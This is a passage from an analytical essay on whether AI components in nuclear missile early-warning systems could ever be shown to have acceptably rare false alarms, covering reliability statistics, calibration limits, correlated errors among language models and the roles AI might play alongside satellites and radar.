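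Out-of-distribution detection is useful for detecting new sensors, faults and some unknown missiles. It is of little use when the meaning of familiar data changes, as happened with the shares in 2010, or when an opponent disguises an attack as routine activity.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can make almost any model give a set of possible answers, such as "missile or aircraft", with a guarantee of how often the set will include the right one. Developers first run the model on *n* cases with known answers and score how badly its output fits the right answer in each case, for example as 100% minus the probability it gave that answer. For a target of 90%, they sort these scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, as the limit. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is within the limit, and it will include the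 right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. It requires only that the new case and the earlier ones be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases was equally probable. A new sensor, a change in meaning, or an opponent who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption.

*Predicted Class Correction* (October 2026) measures what happens when a limit set on clean photographs is applied to corrupted ones. The last column shows the share of sets that contained the right answer divided by the share that were not empty.

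| Corruption | Severity | Sets containing the right answer | Empty sets | Right answer included, when not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84% | 6% | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 75% | 10% | 83% |
| Blur | 3 | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60% | 17% | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5% | 76% | 22% |

An empty set means no answer fits well enough, so it can serve as a warning that something has changed. Under the most severe change in contrast, the method gave an empty set for three-quarters of the images, but almost four out of five of the remaining sets were wrong.

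Rare events cause a separate problem even without a shift. The usual guarantee is an average over all cases, so a system that always answered "no attack" would meet almost any target. Developers can require a separate guarantee for attacks, but a 99% guarantee would need at least 99 past attacks, or about 99,000 years of data. *Predicted Class Correction* tries to estimate limits for classes with no calibration data from the other classes. On standard photographs, its estimates were in the right direction but too small. Simulated attacks could supply the missing data, but the guarantee would cover real attacks only if they were exchangeable with the simulated ones.

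## Whether a very low false-positive rate can be verified

Checking the reference case's false-positive rate would take about 3,000 years of attack-free days. It should still be the easiest of the case's requirements to check, because it needs only days without an attack, and no attack has occurred so far.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a false-positive rate of *p* per day, and a false alarm on one day makes a false alarm on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of *n* days without a false alarm is then

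(1 − p)^n

When the daily probability of a false alarm, *p*, is small, the chance of *n* days without one is very close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the shortcut the rule of three.

For half of its alarms to be real, a system in the reference case can raise at most one false alarm in about 370,000 days. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives a test of 1.1 million days, or 3,000 years, without a false alarm. The test would have to last 27,000 years for 90% of alarms to be real, and 300,000 years for 99%. A single false alarm during the 3,000-year test would extend it to about 4,800 years.

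A system that only just met the requirement would probably fail the test, because it would have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 years without a false alarm. To have a 95% chance, it would need to average one false alarm in 59,000 years.

If a system ran for 40 years without an alarm, which is about as long as anyone could hope to test it, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be one every 13 years. At that rate, little more than 1% of alarms in the reference case would be real. A perfect system would produce the same 40-year record.

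### What testing can show about software

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem too. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. They defined "ultrareliable" as fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. The reference case of one false alarm in 1,000 years, or 8.8 million hours, is just outside that range, and its stricter versions are well within it.

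In their main example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years. Testing many copies would help much less in missile warning, where every copy would receive the same data and tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

Developers normally fix bugs as they find them, and some models predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input was 98% after testers had removed one bug and 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, that wait ranged from 45,000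 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress in testing slows because testers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the rare ones. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

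They also ask what someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate should conclude from a clean record. If a program has run for a time *t₀* without failing, their formula for the chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

However long a warning system has run without an alarm, it has an even chance of running that long again without one. After 40 alarm-free years, the chance of another 1,000 is less than 4%. Even that holds only if nobody changes the software, because a fix can introduce a fault that is worse than the old one.

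Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If their example system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.32 years. The reference case also has one decision a day, and at the same test speed a computer could work through 1.1 million days in about 31 hours. But it is hard to find 1.1 million different and realistic days to test, because 40 years of records contain fewer than 15,000.

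### Adding other evidence to the tests

Besides testing, a developer's good track record or a mathematical proof that rules out some errors may also give reason to trust software. Littlewood and Strigini considered such evidence in 1993 and concluded that it helped only modestly. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, their formula gives a 92% chance that it will succeed on the next. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

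Later researchers found more careful ways to combine the evidence. One is conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system is at least ten times as reliable as it needs to be.

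The same starting point in the reference case would be 75% confidence that false alarms occur no more than once in 10,000 years, when the requirement is once in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 25% lies only just on the wrong side of the requirement. After *n* alarm-free years, the odds that the system meets it are then

3 × e^(n × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000))

Reaching 95% confidence would take about 2,050 years instead of 3,000. Forty years would raise the assessor's confidence from 75% to 75.7%, so nearly all of that confidence would still come from whatever justified the initial 75%.

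That calculation treats the days as independent. Salako and Zhao show that if the assessor has even a slight suspicion that successes tend to come in runs, a long clean record first raises confidence and then lowers it. The later drop is reasonable because a very long run without failures would also occur if the tests were too easy or the test equipment failed to detect errors.

Software so simple that it may have no faults is an exception. If an assessor were 70% sure the software had no faults and put a 10% chance on the tests being correlated, a clean record would never lower the assessor's confidence, though that confidence would level off at 87.5%. Salako and Zhao do not extend this exception to self-driving cars, because those cars rely on imperfect machine learning, and it would be equally hard to extend it to a warning classifier. They also find that a few isolated failures in a long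 test can justify more confidence than none. A developer whose test produced two false alarms, both explained, might therefore have a better case than one whose test produced none.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, take another approach, pairing a highly reliable channel with a second, different one. Their argument does not require measuring how often both would fail together, which is an advantage when joint failures are too rare to observe.

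In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They therefore reject the common reading of the 1993 paper as setting a numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They still think that some requirements cannot be credibly demonstrated before a system enters service.

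### A clean test of an AI screen

A recent AI classifier shows how little a perfect score can prove. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates conversations about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

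In a preliminary test on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and had no false positives. Anthropic does not state how many prompts were harmless, but the number can be estimated. The classifier mislabelled 3.8% of all prompts. Those errors were all misses, and it missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If all of those counted towards the published results, about 80 were harmless.

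By the rule of three, no false positives in 80 trials gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate of 3 ÷ 80, or nearly 4%. If one in 1,000 of the conversations the classifier screens is concerning, the test result is compatible with anything from 2.5% to 100% of its alarms being correct. This range is optimistic, because prompts generated from the same set of examples probably resemble one another, so 80 of them may provide less evidence than 80 independent trials.

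The classifier produced false positives once Anthropic ran it on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic reports that the classifier still performed well, but gives no error rates for real use.

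A company with millions of users could at least collect 1.1 million harmless conversations and pay people to check the ones that the classifier flagged. A missile warning system that makes one decision a day can't collect nearly that many cases.

### The Verification Tax

Calibration is harder to verify than a false-positive rate because a model can be wrong by a different amount at every level of confidence. Wang, an independent researcher, calculated how much harder it is in *The Verification Tax* (April 2026).

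Suppose an auditor has *m* cases with known answers, and the model gets a share *ε* of them wrong. *L* limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change. If *L* is 1, two confidence levels that are 5 points apart can have gaps that differ by at most 5 points. In the worst case, the auditor's estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE) will be wrong by roughly

(L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

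The cube root comes from a trade-off in choosing the number of bins, *B*. If the bins are wide, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a bin, which causes an error of up to *L* ÷ *B*. If the bins are narrow, each contains few cases, and chance adds an error of about √(ε × B ÷ m). The best number of bins makes the two errors equal, which gives the formula. To halve the error, the auditor needs eight times as many cases.

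Wang proves that no other method can do much better in the worst case. For a large Llama model that got 16% of 14,042 MMLU questions wrong, with *L* estimated at 1.4, the formula gives about 0.025, compared with 0.006 for accuracy.

A second result is that an auditor will probably be unable to detect miscalibration if *m* × *ε*, the expected number of errors in the sample, is well below 1. The sample will probably contain no errors, whether the model has the error rate it claims or twice that rate. This reasoning is close to that behind the rule of three. A system that just met the reference case's requirement would make 2.7 errors per million days, so *m* × *ε* would be 0.04 over 40 years. It would take about 1,000 years to reach 1, and even then the auditor would have to distinguish a system expected to make one error from a system expected to make two.

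These results assume that the cases are independent, that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence, and that most scores lie close to the model's true accuracy. The cube-root formula describes what happens as the number of cases grows while the error rate stays fixed. It is a poor guide for early warning, where the error rate is very small and there are few cases. The detection limit rests on a simpler argument and applies better to early warning.

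If a single number, such as the temperature, describes all the miscalibration, the error falls with the square root of *m*, so halving it takes four times as many cases instead of eight. The auditor then has to justify assuming that one number is enough. The error falls at the same rate if the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test. This could work for the launch question, where crews could check a selection of high-scoring tracks, but the attack question has almost no high-scoring days to select.

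Some of Wang's broader claims go further than the theorems. Wang proves that nobody can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without known answers, because the same outputs could be well or badly calibrated depending on what the true answers are. This matters for any plan to let a warning model assess itself. But Wang also writes that self-evaluation provides "zero information", which does not follow from a worst case. Zollo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of mathematics answers by more than half using only the agreement between a model's own answers, as long as the questions stayed similar.

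Wang's experiments are also inconclusive. Wang found no significant link between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration gap in 80% of tests according to the abstract, or 89% according to the results. Some of those correlations appear to be based on only three data points, which is too few to show a link or rule one out.

Wang also concludes that typical gains on seven of 11 well-known benchmarks are too small to verify. Wang reaches this conclusion by dropping an unknown constant from the formula, setting *L* to 1, and applying a limit on measuring calibration to benchmarks that mostly report accuracy. When Wang applied the ordinary limit for accuracy to 64 comparisons between leading models, 77% of the differences were large enough to verify.

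### Counting frames instead of days

The test would still take 3,000 years with a sensor that takes an image every ten seconds. The sensor would produce 1.1 million frames in about four months, but the reference case allows only one false alarm in 3.2 billion frames, so the rule of three requires 9.5 billion frames without a false alarm.

Requiring several consecutive frames to agree before the system raises an alarm would help if errors in those frames were independent. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per frame, the chance of three errors in a row would then be one in a billion. However, sunlight that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If 90% of errors were followed by another, a run of three would begin about once every 1,200 frames.

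A test of reasonable length also cannot confirm that failures are independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, different versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were 1,000 times higher, engineers could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure.

### Simulated days and simulated attacks

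Simulation could supply both the missing days and the missing attacks. To show a hit rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, a system would have to detect 299 attacks in a row. In the reference case, that many real attacks would take 299,000 years to occur, but a computer could simulate them in an afternoon.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. They added that the main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to the test equipment and its ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one. On attack-free days the right answer is always "no attack", so checking the answers is mostly easy, but it remains uncertain whether the test days are realistic.

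Extra simulated runs cannot reveal errors caused by events the simulator leaves out. If something it never produces, such as a faulty chip or a lost message, occurred on one real day in 10,000 and caused a false alarm one time in ten, the system would raise a false alarm about every 270 years on average from this cause alone, even if it had passed a billion simulated days. Likewise, if 4% of real attacks were of a kind the simulator left out and the system missed half of those, its hit rate could not exceed 98%, whatever it scored in the test.

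Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. A false alarm on a realistic simulated day is a clear reason to change the system, but a run without false alarms is convincing only to the extent that the simulator is realistic. Running these tests on live equipment is also risky. In November 1979, a simulated attack reached the warning displays and caused a false alarm.

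### Extrapolating from less extreme scores

Engineers could estimate the false-positive rate without waiting for false alarms. They would fit a curve to the highest scores recorded on days without an attack and extend it to the alarm threshold. Hydrologists use a similar method to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of measurements.

The estimated false-positive rate depends heavily on the curve used to describe the distribution of scores. The table compares three curves that give exactly the same frequency of scores above each of two moderately high levels. Normally distributed scores exceed the lower level on one day in 100 and the higher on one day in 1,000, so forty years of data would contain about 146 days above the lower level and 15 above the higher. The threshold is 4.55 standard deviations above the average, as in the reference case.

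| Shape of the tail | Days above 3.8 standard deviations in 40 years | Time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.1 | 1,000 years | 50% |
| Exponential | 1.7 | 220 years | 18% |
| Power law | 2.7 | 63 years | 6% |

These curves give false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of 16, but nobody could reliably choose between the curves by checking whether one, two or three days exceeded 3.8 standard deviations. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that a software reliability model's accuracy at ordinary failure rates is little reason to expect accuracy at extremely low ones.

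Language models partly avoid this problem because engineers can read the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear. If a model chooses its answers at random according to their probabilities, engineers could replay 40 years of data and add up the probability of "attack" on each day. A total of 0.04 would correspond to one false alarm in 1,000 years. This would be better than counting alarms, but it covers only days like those in the record. If the model gave "attack" a 50% probability on a single day of a new kind, that day would add 0.5 to the total, more than 12 times as much as the previous 40 years combined.

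### When the calculation may be wrong

Each of these methods can produce a very small number that no test can check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask how far to trust such numbers. They were writing about the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A calculated risk, they argue, is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full probability is

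P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

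Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also cite studies that imply errors in 1% to 2% of hospital drug doses. A safety analysis for an American collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a gap in the safety case. *The Verification Tax* also contains a mistake in its appendix, which gives a ratio of about 0.05 where the paper's own formula gives 0.58.

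A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

Now suppose a developer calculates that a warning system will raise one false alarm in 100,000 years, so that 99% of its alarms would be real in the reference case. If the calculation is flawed, assume that the true rate is one in 27 years. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the expected number of false alarms per year is

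0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/27 ≈ 0.00038

| Chance that the calculation is flawed | Expected rate of false alarms | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in 100,000 years | 99% |
| 1% | One in 2,700 years | 73% |
| 10% | One in 270 years | 21% |

A calculation that gave a rate of one false alarm in a million years would hardly help. With the same 1% chance of a flaw, the probability that an alarm was real would still be 73%. A second, independent argument for the original figure would help far more. If it also had a 1% chance of being flawed, both arguments would be wrong only once in 10,000 times, and the probability that an alarm was real would return to almost 99%. That holds only if the two arguments don't share a mistake, such as an error in a simulator they both rely on.

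## Combining sensors and models to lower the requirement

The limit of one false alarm in 1,000 years applies to the whole warning system, so no single component has to meet it. The system uses several sensors to detect missiles, and each can be checked against the others. This is the main objection to the argument so far, and a good one if the components' errors are independent.

If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

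odds of attack after both alarms = prior odds × satellite's likelihood ratio × radar's likelihood ratio

Independence here means that a false alarm or a miss by one detector does not make the same error by the other more likely. Suppose the satellites and the radars each catch 99% of attacks and each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm from either, taken by itself, has a likelihood ratio of 990, which gives a 0.27% chance of attack in the reference case. When both sound, the ratio is 980,000 and the chance of attack is 73%. Each detector raises a false alarm every 2.7 years on average, but both do so on the same day only once in 2,700 years. Requiring both alarms reduces the share of attacks detected from 99% to 98%.

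### Two-stage HIV testing

Doctors combine tests in this way to diagnose HIV. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a test that wrongly flags 0.2% of uninfected people gives about two false positives for every true one, according to *False-Positive HIV Test Results* (2018), a fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Laboratories therefore follow a positive result with a different test.

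Adding a second test can still leave mostly false alarms if the condition is rare enough. Wesolowski, Chavez and colleagues examined more than 5 million specimens in *Routine HIV Test Results in 6 US Clinical Laboratories*. The initial test flagged 41,791 of them, at least 7,505 wrongly. The follow-up test was right 99.4% of the time when it indicated HIV-1, the common form of the virus, but only 4.3% of the time when it indicated HIV-2, which is extremely rare in the United States.

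The World Health Organization now recommends three positive tests in a row before diagnosing HIV. Its *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) cites a model of 100,000 people, 1% of them infected. Requiring three positives instead of two cuts false diagnoses from 47 to 1 and raises missed infections from 10 to 12. The cost rises by less than 0.5%, because only about 1,000 people need the third test.

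That fiftyfold cut assumes the tests do not make the same mistakes, so WHO tells countries to check for this before choosing a combination. *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays* (Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) collected such checks from 14 countries. In eight or nine of them (the paper is inconsistent), at least two tests gave a false positive on the same specimen. Each country compared about 40 pairs of tests on some 230 specimens, so chance alone would produce an overlap in roughly five countries. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the false positives have shared causes. Three pairs that overlapped in Mali did not overlap in Zambia, which suggests that the results of a check in one setting may not hold in another.

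Some errors affect every test at once. According to CDC, laboratories usually run the follow-up on the original specimen. A mislabelled tube would therefore give the wrong person a positive result no matter how many tests the laboratory ran. WHO recommends that, before treatment begins, a different health worker repeat the whole sequence, ideally at a different site.

### When satellite and radar agree

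The American military requires two different sources, normally satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026).

A second satellite can also provide a check on the first. Hayes reports that the theatre warning system's coverage of a region counts as fully adequate only if two infrared sensors can see it from different angles. The second angle helps identify false alarms from reflected sunlight, because a satellite elsewhere would probably not see the same glint. A strong reflection requires the sun, the Earth and the satellite to line up almost exactly (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). A second satellite would not help against a fault on the ground, where both satellites' data may pass through the same processing station.

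Agreement between satellite and radar is strong evidence of a launch, but much weaker evidence of an attack. A research rocket like Norway's in 1995 gives off heat and appears on radar, so both kinds of sensor would correctly detect a launch. A harmless launch can therefore cause both to give a false alarm of an attack, and adding more sensors of either kind would not prevent this.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

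Suppose a share *s* of each detector's false alarms comes from causes that trigger both, and the rest are independent. If each detector's daily false-positive rate is *p*, the joint rate is

s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The table applies this to the satellite and radar example.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Joint false alarms per million days | Time between them | Factor by which the second alarm raises the odds | Share of joint alarms that are real |
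|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2,700 years | 990 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,400 years | 495 | 57% |
| 1% | 11 | 250 years | 90 | 20% |
| 10% | 101 | 27 years | 10 | 2.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 2.7 years | 1 | 0.27% |

Even if 99% of each detector's false alarms were independent, the 1% with a shared cause would produce ten times as many joint false alarms as coincidence would. A third detector would not help if the same causes triggered it too. For half of joint alarms to be real, no more than about one false alarm in 600 could have a shared cause.

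Nobody could confirm a share that small by observing the detectors. In 40 years, each detector would raise about 15 false alarms. Even if none of them coincided, the upper limit on the common share from the rule of three would still be about 20%. At that limit, there would be a joint false alarm every 14 years.

### How independent are AI models?

Developers might hope to get independent evidence by running several AI models on the same data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two models make the same false-positive error:

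joint rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. When errors are rare and equally frequent, *ρ* nearly equals the share of errors with a common cause, so a correlation of 0.01 would give the 1% row of the table.

Measured correlations are far higher. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open language models to judge true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their answers. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. This hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim, partly because the models made so many errors that their errors often coincided by chance. At error rates of one in 1,000, almost all joint errors would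 come from the correlation, and the same reduction would cut them by more than a quarter. The joint error rate would still be nearly 100 times the reference case's limit.

Two models with error rates of one in 1,000 and a correlation of 0.25 between their errors would raise a joint false alarm about every 11 years. The interval may be longer, because the models in the test accepted nearly 30% of false claims, and correlation can fall as errors become rarer. If the errors followed the normal model, a correlation of 0.25 at that error rate would fall to about 0.03 at one in 1,000, and joint false alarms would occur about every 90 years.

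However, the normal model can underestimate how often language models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a normal model fitted to the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, but the lower end of its 95% range, 3.0%, is still above the prediction.

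More accurate models can be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

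Forecasts matter more for judging whether a launch is an attack. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

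Long before language models, an experiment by Knight and Leveson, recounted in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), showed that separately written versions of a program can fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the same for programs written by twelve AI models. Majority voting produced less than half the gain it would have if the programs had failed independently. Using different models helped somewhat, but changing the prompt made almost no difference.

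The reference case requires almost no overlap between the models' failures. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 among five models on 500 calculation problems and concluded that combining them could still help, because no two failed on exactly the same problems. That is reasonable when the aim is to get a few more answers right, but the overlap is too high for the reference case. Choosing diverse models may not reduce it enough. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could be due to chance.

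### Shared data and shared feeds

Sensor classifiers may be more independent than chatbots, but shared training data can link their errors too. Li, Sarna and Lin trained different kinds of models on the same data in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). When predicting house prices, two popular tree-based methods made errors with a correlation above 0.7. When classifying photographs, image-recognition networks made errors that were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of models, so using a different design can help. Eight otherwise identical models, each missing a different input, still made moderately to strongly correlated errors.

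Missile warning models would probably learn from the same archive of launches, and perhaps from the same simulated attacks. If the simulations left something out, every model trained on them would have the same gap.

A single model that reads every sensor could do more damage, because one mistake in the model could look like agreement between sensors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that AI interacts across nuclear systems instead of operating as a separate piece of hardware. The software the Defense Innovation Unit wants, for example, might interpret both satellite and radar data.

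Richter and Tom see this danger in Chinese research on merging sensor data with machine learning. Merging can reduce noise and compensate for the loss of a sensor, but officers may no longer be able to tell which sensor detected what, and might then rely on one confident verdict instead of two separate confirmations. Richter and Tom suggest that a separate algorithm for each sensor would be a sign that the two-source check is still in place. They base their assessment of China on published papers and acknowledge that its actual rules are hard to determine. Separate algorithms could still share mistakes from training, but sunlight in the satellite data could not cause errors in a model that used only radar data.

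### What one AI component would have to deliver

If a conventional sensor supplies a likelihood ratio of 990, an AI component needs a ratio of only about 370 to make an attack as likely as not. With a 99% hit rate, that allows a false alarm on one day in 370, or about one a year. Under the normal model, this requires a d′ of 5.1 instead of 6.9, which is much easier to reach but still well above the airport explosives detector's 3.3. For 90% of joint alarms to be real, the AI component could raise a false alarm on only one day in 3,400, which requires a d′ of 5.8.

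The component has to achieve this when the other sensor has already raised an alarm. The ratio that matters is

probability that the AI agrees with the sensor's alarm during an attack ÷ probability that it agrees with a false one

An AI model might give a false alarm on one ordinary day in 370, but on one in ten of the days when the sensor gives a false alarm, because whatever triggers the sensor also tends to trigger the model. After a sensor alarm, the model's alarm would then multiply the odds of a real attack by about 10 instead of 370, and fewer than 3% of joint alarms would be real.

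Testing this directly would require about 1,100 false alarms from the sensor without the AI wrongly agreeing with any of them. At one false alarm every 1,000 days, collecting them would take 3,000 years, as long as testing the whole system. Engineers could lower the sensor's threshold to produce more false alarms, but those would be milder and perhaps easier to reject. The argument for independence therefore has to rest mainly on design features, such as different physics, separate data links and different software.

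### How one bad score spoils the rest

When software multiplies likelihood ratios, it multiplies their errors too. Suppose a satellite alarm has a true ratio of 990 and an AI model gives a ratio of 1,000 when the correct figure is 10. The software would calculate a 73% chance of attack when the true chance is 2.6%. If three components each overstated their ratio threefold, the final odds would be 27 times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but models with similar training may well err in the same direction.

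Treating correlated evidence as independent has the same effect, even if each component is well calibrated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

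9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time. Assuming independence therefore overstates the odds of a correct answer about a thousandfold, at roughly 10,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of opinion.

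Multiplying the scores also means that one extreme score can outweigh all the others. The simple brightness model described earlier gave odds of 70 billion to 1 that an object unlike any in its training data was a missile. If software treated that number as a likelihood ratio for an attack, the combined probability would exceed 99.9% even if the radar detected nothing.

Developers can limit the damage by capping each ratio at the highest value that tests support. For example, 3,000 attack-free test days without a false alarm would justify a ratio of at most about 1,000. Requiring separate alarms to agree has a similar effect, because even a very high score then can't make up for the lack of a radar alarm.

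### AI as a filter

Many supporters of AI in early warning want it to remove false alarms. Agahi argues that AI could help operators rule them out and focus on credible threats. A former White House official says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, but that the decision to launch must stay with the president. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many experts who fear that AI could be destabilising also see stabilising effects, such as better warning.

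One advantage of a filter is that it cannot create new alarms, because it acts only on existing ones. Suppose a system produces one false alarm every 27 years, and a filter removes 80% of them, roughly the cut that Northrop Grumman's software made in false tracks. If the filter also discards 1% of real alarms, then over 100,000 years it removes 2,920 false alarms and causes about one more missed attack. The share of alarms that are real rises from 2.6% to 12%.

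The filter is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 2,920 times as bad as a false alarm, and that ratio depends on what the alarm sets off. With the illustrative ratios used earlier, the filter is worthwhile before bombers disperse (1,000) but not before someone wakes an officer (100,000). A filter is therefore more useful late in the chain than at the start, where false alarms do little harm and a missile the filter discards may never be checked again. The American rulebook reflects a similar concern in theatre warning. Hayes reports that it classes a missed missile as a "mission failure", while a false report requires a cancellation message.

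A filter that loses few real alarms on average can also lose most of those of one particular kind. In Wesolowski and colleagues' data, the follow-up HIV test was negative for 424 of 528 very recent infections. If laboratories had relied on it as a filter, they would have missed only about 1.3% of all the infections found, but 80% of the very recent ones. They avoided this by testing for the virus's genetic material, although 881 specimens never received that test. A missile filter could likewise do well on average and still discard most attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

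### When AI may raise the alarm itself

The next table compares possible roles for the same AI component, which catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100. The satellites and radars are the same as in the earlier example, and all errors are independent.

| Role of the AI component | Time between false alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
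| None (satellite and radar must agree) | 2,700 years | 98.0% | 73% |
| Filter (all three must agree) | 270,000 years | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Tiebreaker (any two must agree) | 130 years | 99.97% | 12% |
| May raise an alarm alone | 100 days | 99.98% | 0.03% |

The filter's result depends heavily on independence, but even if the AI agreed with every joint false alarm, it would not add any. In the other two roles, it could. As a tiebreaker, the same AI would make false alarms about 20 times as frequent. Similarly, WHO advises against using a third HIV test to decide the diagnosis when the first two disagree. In one study it cites, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false-positive results.

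Combining sensors does not lower the accuracy required of an AI that can raise an alarm alone. The AI would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 years for half of all alarms to be real, and no practical test could verify that rate.

This role is attractive because it catches almost every attack, which may matter most to a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by Richter and Tom, found that the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed detections.

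An opponent could also exploit the two roles in different ways. To defeat a filter, it has to make real missiles look harmless. If AI can raise an alarm alone, anyone able to feed it false data could start a crisis without launching anything.

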